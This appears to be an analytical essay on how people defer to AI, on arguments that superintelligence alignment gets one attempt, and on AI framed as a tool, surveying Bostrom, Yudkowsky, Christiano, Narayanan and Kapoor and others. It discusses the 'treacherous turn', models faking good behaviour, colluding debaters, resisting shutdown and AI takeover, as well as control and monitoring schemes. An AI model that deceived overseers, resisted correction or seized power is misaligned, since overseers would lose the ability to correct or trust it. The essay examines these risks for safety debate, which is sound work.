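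In both experiments, people expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral, so Bostrom's orthogonality thesis seems unintuitive to them. But on average they expected even the more intelligent AI to be less moral than a human.

A third experiment asked 362 people to rate OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough. When they read that the breakthrough had made it "super intelligent", their average rating of its morality rose only from 3.22 to 3.46. When they read instead that it had become "super moral", the rating rose from 3.18 to 5.08. Most people apparently wouldn't accept an AI as a better moral judge than themselves just because it is more intelligent.

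The first two experiments had no neutral description, so they cannot show whether the optimistic text raised trust or the pessimistic text lowered it. The texts also gave people different information about what AI can do, so the difference in trust may come from changed expectations of AI rather than from the way it was described.

### Taking an AI's advice

Whether people accept a particular piece of advice is a better measure of deference than how much they say they trust AI. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* compared how people responded to advice from an AI and from a human in two experiments. They generally took longer to evaluate the AI's advice, and in the second experiment they agreed with it less often when the case was difficult. The researchers concluded that people are more cautious about advice from an algorithm. Deference matters most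 in difficult cases, so this is some evidence against the idea that people readily defer to anything called AI.

In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, however, participants preferred an AI's ethical advice to a human expert's about 60% of the time. Participants may have liked what the advice recommended or how well it was written, without considering AI an authority on ethics.

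Liu and Moore (2025) found that people's judgements of AI in moral cases depend partly on whether its beliefs match their own. Counting how often people accept an AI's advice will overstate deference, because it includes the times they already agreed. A better experiment would record each person's opinion first, then count how often they changed it after the AI disagreed. It would also check whether they changed their minds because of the AI's reasons or merely because of its answer.

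Religious people may be especially likely to ask AI for moral advice. In two surveys of 695 Americans in March and September 2025, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026, *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*) found that people who were more religious, or who prayed and attended services more often, asked chatbots for moral advice more often. Geraci's remark that a world without gods has "plenty of room for substitutes" might suggest the opposite, that non-believers would be the ones to turn to AI.

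Zheng and colleagues think the main reason is that religious people seek more moral advice in general, which they measured by asking about 13 other sources, none of them AI or explicitly religious. A secondary reason was that religious people were more likely to see chatbots as trusted moral authorities. For most of them, a chatbot is probably one more adviser rather than a new god. The surveys can't show that religion causes the difference, and they measured how often people sought advice, not whether they followed it.

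People may also welcome an AI's answers but object to giving it a position of authority. Zheng and colleagues mention an AI "priest" on Catholic.com that lost its clerical title within two days of launching, after a public backlash. The people who complained may not have been typical Catholics, but they objected at least partly to the title, which seems to have made the AI less acceptable to them.

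### Letting AI decide

Another of Tully and colleagues' studies asked 1,099 people whether a human or an AI should make the key decision in each of 26 tasks, including hiring and firing employees and recommending a romantic partner. People who got ten fewer questions right on the 25-question test leaned about half a point further towards AI on a seven-point scale. Leaving a hiring decision to an AI is a form of deference, but because the question asked people to compare AI with a human, someone could choose AI because they distrust human managers.

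Some people object to AI regardless of how well it performs. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants did not oppose the four uses of AI it examined, but most of those who did said they would still object even if AI proved beneficial. The researchers take this as a sign that the opposition comes from moral intuitions. A more impressive AI would probably not persuade these people to let it make decisions.

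None of these researchers asked people what they want alignment to achieve, and people's level of trust in AI doesn't show this. Two people may both be confident that an AI gives good medical advice, yet one may want doctors to be able to overrule it while the other wants it to run the hospital. Similarly, someone who thinks AI is dangerous might want developers to make it perfectly safe before they release it, or might prefer a weaker system that people can switch off. A survey could ask whether people would keep the power to overrule an AI that was right more often than they were, and what mistakes they would accept to keep that power.

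## The argument that a godlike AI must be aligned perfectly or not at all

Some alignment researchers believe that people will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Most dangerous technologies became safer because people survived the early failures and learned from them. Investigators study each plane crash, for example, and engineers then change the next plane. These researchers expect that nobody could do the same after a superintelligence went wrong. Their argument runs like this:

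1. A superintelligence could overpower anyone who tried to stop it.
2. If its goals were bad for people, they could never undo the harm.
3. Methods that worked on weaker AI systems may fail on this one, and nobody can find out safely.
4. The first attempt at aligning it therefore has to succeed.

### From great power to a single attempt

In his 2014 book, Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. Whether any project gets one depends largely on how far ahead it is and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the change takes a week, a project with a six-month lead will finish before its rivals start. If it takes ten years, the rivals will be close behind throughout, and their own AI systems might be able to resist the leader's.

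Bostrom also explains why testing might not reveal that an AI has bad goals. A clever AI with such goals would behave well while it was weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and would pursue them once nobody could stop it. He calls this the "treacherous turn".

Yudkowsky gives further reasons in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a long list of ways he expects alignment to fail. Developers can only train an AI in situations where its mistakes do no great harm, and then have to hope that the training carries over to situations where a mistake would be fatal. Before an AI is able to defeat its developers, they can stage a fake chance for it to do so and train it not to take it, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce shallow patches that would break in a much smarter system. He compares the problem to evolution, which shaped people to leave descendants but produced people who use contraception.

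*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares aligning a superintelligence with launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they can't reach it to make repairs after launch. The comparison explains why thorough testing may not be enough. But space agencies lost many early probes and built better ones afterwards, so the comparison fits the argument only if losing one probe would end all space travel.

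### A lower bar than perfection

Even if the first attempt at alignment has to succeed, it doesn't have to be perfect, just as a parachute has to open the first time but doesn't have to be the best one ever made.

Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success in "AGI Ruin". He would accept an AI that carried out one enormous task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would consider alignment solved if anyone survived. He explicitly doesn't ask for an AI that shares human values exactly, or for certainty that it won't kill everyone. His goal is still all-or-nothing, because he expects failure to kill everyone.

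In 2004 he wanted a superintelligence to carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, but by 2022 he thought this was far too complicated to teach an AI at the first attempt. He considered a corrigible AI with one limited job somewhat more feasible, though still beyond current methods. The job would be a "pivotal act", meaning one that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is destroying all the GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, though he says he doesn't recommend it. He thinks a weaker and safer AI wouldn't be enough, because another developer would soon build a stronger one.

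In both years, Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful, so that expectation can't explain why he lowered his goal. He had become more pessimistic about what engineers could achieve in one attempt. His case doesn't fit critics' claim that imagining a godlike AI makes people demand perfection.

Near-perfect values matter if the AI is a sovereign, which acts on its own judgement and never has to stop. In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has every human value except a dislike of boredom, and so might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. A small error in the AI's values could therefore make the future almost worthless. If people could interrupt the AI after the first few repetitions, they would notice the missing value and correct the error. The need for perfect values comes from the decision to leave the AI uncorrected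 as well as from its power.

### "Meditations on Moloch"

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes an openly religious version of the argument in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice their children. Alexander, borrowing from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", uses the name for any competition that forces everyone to give up what they value to keep up. He imagines rats on an island with plenty of food, who have time to make art until the island fills up. Then rats that give up art to find more food outbreed the others, and the art disappears even if every rat wanted to keep it.

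Alexander thinks better technology will let this process go much further. Companies could replace all their workers, and digital minds that can edit themselves could remove their own capacity for love if it slowed them down. A country that refused to compete this way would lose to one that did. He concludes that human values will survive only if something that shares them takes charge and is strong enough to end the competition everywhere. Following Bostrom's book, he expects people to "lift something to Heaven" soon, which could be either Moloch or a god on humanity's side that can defeat Moloch.

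On this view, people need a godlike AI to save them, and that AI must be a sovereign with good values. This is a much higher standard than the one Yudkowsky set in 2022. Alexander also quotes Bostrom's suggestion that people might keep the Milky Way while AI takes the other galaxies, and answers that Moloch would not leave people even the Milky Way.

The argument doesn't depend on describing competition as a god. Economists make much the same argument about overfishing, where boats that hold back lose to boats that don't, until few fish are left for anyone. But they also describe remedies, such as quotas, that reduce the damage without ending competition. Describing competition as a god makes those remedies look hopeless, because a god seems too powerful for a quota to restrain.

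Alexander accepts that people can cooperate and that technology could help them do it. But he thinks cooperation works only while the people cooperating hold most of the power, and he expects a superintelligence to take that power from them. Readers can dispute this forecast without discussing gods. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for instance, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although each could have gained by leaving the effort to others. Alexander may still be right about AI, because an agreement not to build dangerous AI would have to withstand much stronger temptations.

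### How much second chances help

Suppose people make 1,000 risky decisions about powerful AI, such as whether to let a new model run a power grid, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. If no disaster can be undone, the chance of surviving all the decisions is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If people can catch and reverse nine in ten disasters, the chance of permanent disaster falls to 0.01% per decision, and the chance of survival rises to about 90%.

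More generally, if each of *n* decisions has a chance *p* of failing and people can reverse a share *r* of the failures, the chance of survival is (1 − *p* × (1 − *r*))ⁿ.

| Share of failures that people can reverse | Chance of surviving 1,000 decisions | Chance of surviving 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 99% | 90% |

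This calculation does not depend on whether the AI is like a god. A germ in a laboratory has no intelligence, but if its escape would start an unstoppable epidemic, the staff have to contain it on the first attempt. An AI with godlike abilities that reliably gave back control whenever people asked, on the other hand, would allow many attempts to align it.

Power and reversibility are still connected, because an AI strong enough to resist correction can decide whether people get another attempt. Some people use "godlike" to mean that nobody could ever overrule the AI. Irreversibility is then part of the definition, so anyone who accepts the description has accepted the most important premise without an argument for it.

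Even if nine in ten failures can be reversed, the chance of survival falls back to 37% over 10,000 decisions. Any constant risk will eventually lead to disaster if people keep taking it, so long-term safety requires the risk to keep falling. If the chance of permanent disaster starts at 0.1% per decision and halves after every 100 decisions because people learn from experience, the chance of survival levels off at about 82%.

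Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to specify when developers can tolerate some errors. They distinguish low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can't do great harm, from high-stakes settings, where even one can. The most harm an AI can do before developers correct it is roughly *ρ* × *k*, where *ρ* is the most harm a single decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions the AI makes before they retrain it. If each decision can cost at most £1,000 and developers retrain the AI after every 50 decisions, they risk losing about £50,000 before each retraining. If a single decision can be catastrophic, retraining more often won't make the AI safe.

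In a low-stakes setting, repeated correction can bring an AI's average performance close to that of a perfectly aligned AI, provided developers reward exactly the right behaviour. The AI's total shortfall then grows no faster than the square root of the number of decisions, so quadrupling the number of decisions halves the limit on the average shortfall per decision.

Buhl and colleagues apply this to an AI that does research inside an AI company. One copy only answers questions and can't run code. Another works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case that such a system is safe, and they assume that it isn't extremely superhuman. This assumption matters because an AI that could persuade its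 users of anything could do enormous harm just by answering questions.

### When failures have the same cause

The survival figures are calculated as if failures were independent. They may not be, because thousands of decisions could depend on copies of one model, and several safety methods could fail for the same reason.

A shared cause of failure can improve the overall odds. Suppose the only danger in the 1,000 decisions is a 0.1% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that would make them all fail. Each decision is as risky as before, but the chance of surviving them all is 99.9%, compared with 37% if the risks were independent, because the disasters would all happen together. But survival then depends entirely on whether the model has the flaw. If the chance of that is really 30%, taking more care over each decision won't help, and people are back to something like a single attempt.

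Shared causes of failure are much more harmful to safety methods, because people use several methods in the hope that at least one will work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten methods fail is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single method.

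Even a small overlap in the methods' weaknesses greatly raises the chance that they all fail. If a condition that defeats all ten has a 1% chance of occurring, the chance that they all fail is at least 1%, or a hundred million times the figure for independent methods. An eleventh method with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

Dung and Mai compared seven real alignment methods with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people prefer. A variant uses another AI, guided by written principles, to judge the answers. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI. All three might fail if:

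- AI's abilities jumped suddenly or went far beyond human level;
- models learned early in training to fake good behaviour;
- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, made a model behave badly in general;
- judging a piece of work was about as hard as doing it;
- good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations.

Several of these conditions are also on Yudkowsky's list, so if he is right about them, combining the three methods would add little protection.

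Other methods have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. This could expose a deceptive model, but not if both systems colluded. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. It isn't vulnerable to collusion, but it might fail if the model had learned early to deceive. Dung and Mai think the two methods together would cover nearly all of the seven conditions, though both still depend on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. Scientist AI, a more radical proposal, would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It has few of the usual weaknesses, but companies would probably have to accept a less capable system.

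These judgements about what could go wrong aren't based on measured failure rates, so they don't show how likely the methods are to fail together. But they do suggest that a mediocre method with unusual weaknesses can be more useful than a better one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

### What Christiano accepts and what he rejects

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, accepts much of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin". He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will permanently take control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and he agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt. But he says Yudkowsky confuses this with the claim that people can't learn anything useful beforehand. Christiano argues that researchers can create small examples of alignment failures, including models that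 fake good behaviour, and study them before any system is dangerous enough to take over.

Christiano also expects the critical attempt to come less suddenly. He thinks that before any AI can easily overpower humanity with a new technology, weaker systems will have either done serious harm in more ordinary ways or greatly advanced human research. He expects AI to improve AI much as people do, through research, and to get better at it gradually. By the time it can double the speed of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. Developers train models continuously as their abilities grow, so their methods don't have to keep working across one huge leap from weak systems to superintelligent ones.

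He is also sceptical about decisive advantage, because he thinks governments would see a company with overwhelming power as a threat to their existence and would respond more strongly than Yudkowsky expects. He adds that checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it, so people could use an AI's alignment research even if they couldn't do it themselves. The Riemann proof supports this point in mathematics, but alignment researchers have no program that can check their conclusions line by line.

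Christiano does not find this very reassuring. Companies can sell valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder, even if the scientific problem is more manageable than Yudkowsky believes.

One commenter on the post disagreed with both men about this, arguing that many products will need alignment. Nobody can use an AI to run a power grid if it keeps acting unsafely. Commercial pressure will probably fix faults that customers notice, but it won't fix an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to take over. Another commenter questioned Christiano's claim that AI would make human alignment researchers obsolete while it was still worse than people in many ways. Christiano withdrew the claim, though he still expected AI's contribution to be large.

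A more serious difficulty, raised in a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, is that progress might be gradual until AI can do research by itself, and then jump to superintelligence unless someone interrupts it. Developers might find it hard to stop at a system that is good enough to help with alignment but not yet far beyond human ability. Christiano's hopes depend on people having such systems long enough to use them, and on what they learn still applying to the systems that come next.

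Yudkowsky's confidence that people will fail seems too strong for the evidence, since much of it rests on analogies like the one with evolution. But Christiano's objections don't show that people will succeed. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he discussed a risk of about 10%, or more if powerful AI came soon. He suggested that a much better understanding of the problem might cut that to 5%, and that one more researcher might contribute a thousandth of the improvement. That would reduce the risk by one in 20,000, which he considered worthwhile. The calculation makes sense only if partial progress has value.

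Christiano valued partial progress, but in his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky he still saw a good chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity.

A person can have a graded goal and still expect things to go badly. If each of the 1,000 decisions had a 1% chance of disaster instead of 0.1%, the chance of survival without second chances would be close to zero. Reversing nine in ten failures would raise it to about 37%, which is a huge improvement, but people would still be more likely to die than to survive.

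### Banning superintelligence or slowing it down

If people have only one attempt and will probably fail, the obvious policy is not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law with a similar aim.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban developing or deploying any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

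This definition would outlaw an AI that merely matched people, although most theorists use "superintelligence" to mean something far more capable. A low threshold is sensible if developers might pass the dangerous point without noticing, but it would also ban systems whose mistakes people could still correct.

The rest of the bill is less absolute. It would pause advanced AI only until a new federal agency had written safety rules, after which developers could seek approval for their systems. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command.

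*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Both described the stakes as enormous without comparing AI to a god.

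Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Even an American ban might not be enough. Yudkowsky argued in "AGI Ruin" that if the leading developers hold back, they only delay the danger unless progress in both chips and software stops worldwide.

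In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development but not stop it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the choices of developers and governments can make the risk very small, though never zero. He thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Instead, he proposes laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. He also wants a speed limit on using AI to improve AI.

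Yudkowsky doesn't think the odds are fixed either. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He and Amodei disagree about how much of the risk developers can remove with what they know today.

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of Amodei's plan voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Parekh writes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed its next model by about six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

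A company that waits alone risks falling behind its competitors. A law would make its American competitors wait too, but not its foreign ones.

The waiting periods will reduce risk only if testers can find the important faults in that time and the company can still fix them. Two weeks may be enough to discover that a model writes insecure code or resists instructions, but even 90 days might not expose a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Outside evaluators would help most if their methods had different weaknesses from the company's.

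Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. If he shared Yudkowsky's forecast, he would presumably want something much closer to a ban, whether or not he thought of AI as a god.

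## AI described as a tool

The case for getting alignment right the first time assumes an AI that nobody could correct afterwards. People who call AI a tool expect to go on correcting and replacing it, as they do with other software. Their description combines three claims:

1. The AI has no aims of its own.
2. People direct what it does.
3. People answer for the results.

A calculator is a tool in three senses. It has no aims of its own, someone directs it, and someone is responsible for it. Other things are tools in only one or two of these senses. A guide dog has its own aims, but its handler directs it and its owner is responsible for it. A landmine has no aims, but nobody directs it once it is in the ground, and decades later there may be nobody left who is responsible for it. An AI could likewise be a tool in one sense and not in another.

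### Tools by design

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized Yudkowsky's organization, then called the Singularity Institute, for overlooking a safer kind of AI. Karnofsky distinguished agents from tools. Both would first work out which action would best achieve some goal, given the available data. An agent would then carry out the action, while a tool would show the user the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, and let the user decide. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans a route but doesn't drive the car.

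Yudkowsky replied that a powerful tool's plans would have too many consequences for anyone to read. Google Maps can fit a whole route on a screen, but a plan to cure cancer might affect millions of things. The tool would need a model of what people care about to pick out the ones worth mentioning, and giving it that model is a large part of the alignment problem.

The writer Gwern Branwen objected on different grounds in 2016, arguing that economic pressure will turn tools into agents even if tools are safer. A trading firm that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose money to one that doesn't. Agents may also learn faster, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run.

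Events have mostly supported Branwen's view. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that could write and edit entire files. They could make that change without rejecting the idea of tool AI, because agents were more useful.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, hoped to avoid a single powerful agent in another way. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he expected AI to develop as "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each do a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents while another designs computer chips. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could, including developing new services, but none would need a long-term goal of its own. The services would still speed up AI research, with people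 combining and supervising them.

Drexler was about half right. AI now does a good deal of the work of improving AI, and people assign much of that work as limited tasks. But the leading companies train general models rather than thousands of separate specialized systems, partly because what a model learns from one kind of work helps it with others. The same model can translate a contract, help design a chip and manage a long project, so there is very little difference between the service and the agent.

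Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build an AI that has no aims. He and his colleagues proposed this "Scientist AI" in 2025. One part would suggest theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. The system could also supervise agents by estimating the chance of serious harm before an agent acted. Other software would block the action if the chance was too high.

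Someone could still use a Scientist AI to build an agent. A user could ask it which action would most probably achieve some goal, carry out that action and ask again, and a short program could repeat those steps without the user. The AI's lack of aims would protect people only while they chose not to use it this way, and the pressure Branwen described would tempt them to do so.

### AI as normal technology

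In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". They think people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they focus less on how engineers design an AI than on the companies, laws and working habits around it. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is minor.

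"AI as Normal Technology" presents the phrase "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and advice on how to treat it. A reader who likes the label may therefore accept the prediction and the advice too.

On this view, AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast the underlying methods improve. Companies first have to build products, and then people have to reorganize their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned them around the production line. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an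 infection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the concept of superintelligence as it is usually defined. They doubt that anyone can rank species or machines on a single scale of intelligence, and they think a system's power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, matters more. People today have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but much more power, because of their knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI. They expect AI alone to far outperform such people at few real tasks. In particular, they predict that it won't do much better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

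The distinction between intelligence and power is useful because it separates two steps that lead to disaster. A capable AI first has to gain a great deal of power and then use it against people. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to prevent the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first by limiting what people allow an AI to control.

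Their comparison between AI and people who use it is less convincing. They concede that in chess, a person with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it. The pair is never weaker than the AI alone, because the person can always copy its moves. But this is true however much better the AI is than the person, so it can't show that the person is in control.

### A smaller job for alignment

Someone who thinks an AI will stay a tool can ask less of alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor credit it with making chatbots less offensive and biased, and with discouraging casual misuse. They don't expect it to stop determined criminals, because a model often can't tell what its work is for. A request for a persuasive email may look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An AI with access to the user's private data might judge better, but that access would create new dangers. Narayanan and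 Kapoor would put most of the effort into defences outside the model, such as email filters and secure browsers.

They treat the risk of an AI turning on people in much the same way. They doubt that anyone would put a machine as literal-minded as Bostrom's paperclip maker in charge of anything important. If someone sent a robot to buy paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before it ran a factory. They acknowledge that an AI that only pretended to behave well would not be caught this way, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that AI itself can help solve.

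They want oversight that falls between trusting the AI completely and having a person approve everything it does. They think requiring constant approval usually leads the person to approve actions without checking them, or makes the system lose out to a faster, less safe competitor. They prefer regular audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can undo.

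When AI is described as a tool, alignment can succeed by degrees, and each measure that makes accidents rarer counts as progress. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with a guarantee that future superintelligence will share human values, which they call a "fuzzy and unrealistic" standard. But they can accept partial success only because they expect other defences to work when alignment fails.

### Resilience or restriction

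Resilience means being able to absorb harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or forbidding developers to publish their models. They object that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread. If only a few companies could build it, a fault in one model could also affect everyone who relied on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

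Most of the measures they recommend would help whether or not superintelligence arrives. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more expertise in government and a healthy press. But they also favour competition and openly available models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

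Kapoor and Narayanan developed the case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers might justify stopping companies from selling some products. They answer that governments have been able to restrict nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and openly available models are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions on AI would have to become steadily harsher to keep working.

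They prefer the example of software security. Programs that search for security flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders used them to fix their own systems. The same approach in biology would include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that the American government has done little to build resilience so far.

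A delay of a few months may be worth more than they suggest if defenders use it well, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time. The larger problem is that resilience works by making failures reversible, so it works well against fraud and partly against an epidemic, but not against an AI that has permanently taken power.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly within two to ten years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims.

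The first dispute is about how fast people will adopt AI. The group thinks the boldest users determine the speed of adoption, and that cautious hospitals matter less than the doctors who work in them. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that such figures exaggerate adoption, because 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Both can be right, but hours are a poor measure of deference, since a doctor needs only a minute to ask about a treatment and follow the answer.

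The group also doubts that the outside world firmly limits how fast AI can progress. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because companies couldn't safely let them learn from crashes. But teenagers learn to drive in months, so a machine that learned as efficiently could too. One commenter, who had taught people to ride motorcycles, replied that learners seem to arrive with much of the skill already, perhaps because evolution gave them balance. If so, AI may have more to learn than a teenager does. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the group on AI research than they sound. Both sides expect its automation to increase gradually, but the group points out that a gradual increase can still be very steep.

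To defend the idea of superintelligence, the AI Futures Project borrows a joke from a paper that pretends to prove no machine could ever be larger than a human. Like intelligence, size has no single definition, and a long thin snake is bigger than a person in one way and smaller in another. Yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than both. The group also sees no reason why the limit of ability should be at the human level. Forecasting, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples, has improved a good deal since the 1980s because people have found better ways to select forecasters and combine their guesses. The group's reply is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, though it doesn't show how far above human ability the limit is.

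The fourth dispute matters most for alignment. The group agrees that oversight and security can control AI systems of roughly human ability, and that this could provide valuable time, but it doubts they would work on much more capable systems. Good passwords stop ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. Besides using passwords, these agencies try to make sure that their own staff are loyal. Similarly, the group wants AI that has no wish to attack people.

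Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the earth. The AI Futures Project replies that skilled forecasters also differ tenfold in their estimates of the risk of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not call speculative, and that in early 2020 many people dismissed a COVID pandemic for lack of proof. The asteroid comparison seems to support the AI Futures Project, because astronomers who see a 2% chance of impact keep watching the asteroid. If research could settle whether a risk is real, that is a reason to do the research rather than assume a good result.

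The last dispute is about whether to plan now for dangers that may be decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is futile to plan in detail for what follows the world they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned for computers. The group answers that people now wish earlier generations had acted sooner on climate change and antibiotic resistance. But it counts Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies, since both sides want transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The two sides want different things from alignment largely because they forecast different kinds of AI, and the group accepts that the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor favor might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as they expect.

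### Tools that do a day's work alone

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites figures from the evaluator METR showing that the length of task at which the best systems succeed half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. METR also found that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.

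An agent on a task like that makes many choices that nobody reviews as they happen. It pursues the aim it was given, so asking whether it has aims "of its own" is less useful than asking what it will do in situations its instructions don't cover. People still choose the task and can reject the result, so they direct the work more as a client directs a builder than as a carpenter directs a saw.

Narayanan thinks this still leaves people in charge. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk to AI researchers, he compared knowledge workers to crane operators, who let the machine do the lifting but control where the load goes. He said that writing code was only about a third of software engineers' work, and that the rest, deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it, has not shrunk. He also reported that AI agents' accuracy had risen sharply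 over roughly two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, a company could safely hand over work to it if it always succeeds at the same tasks, but not if it might fail unpredictably at any of them.

Some of his evidence soon became dated. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. Four months later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, though in a field where computers can check the answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote after doing open-ended research on their own. This is compatible with METR's finding, since an AI that can't yet run a research project alone may still greatly speed up the people who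 do.

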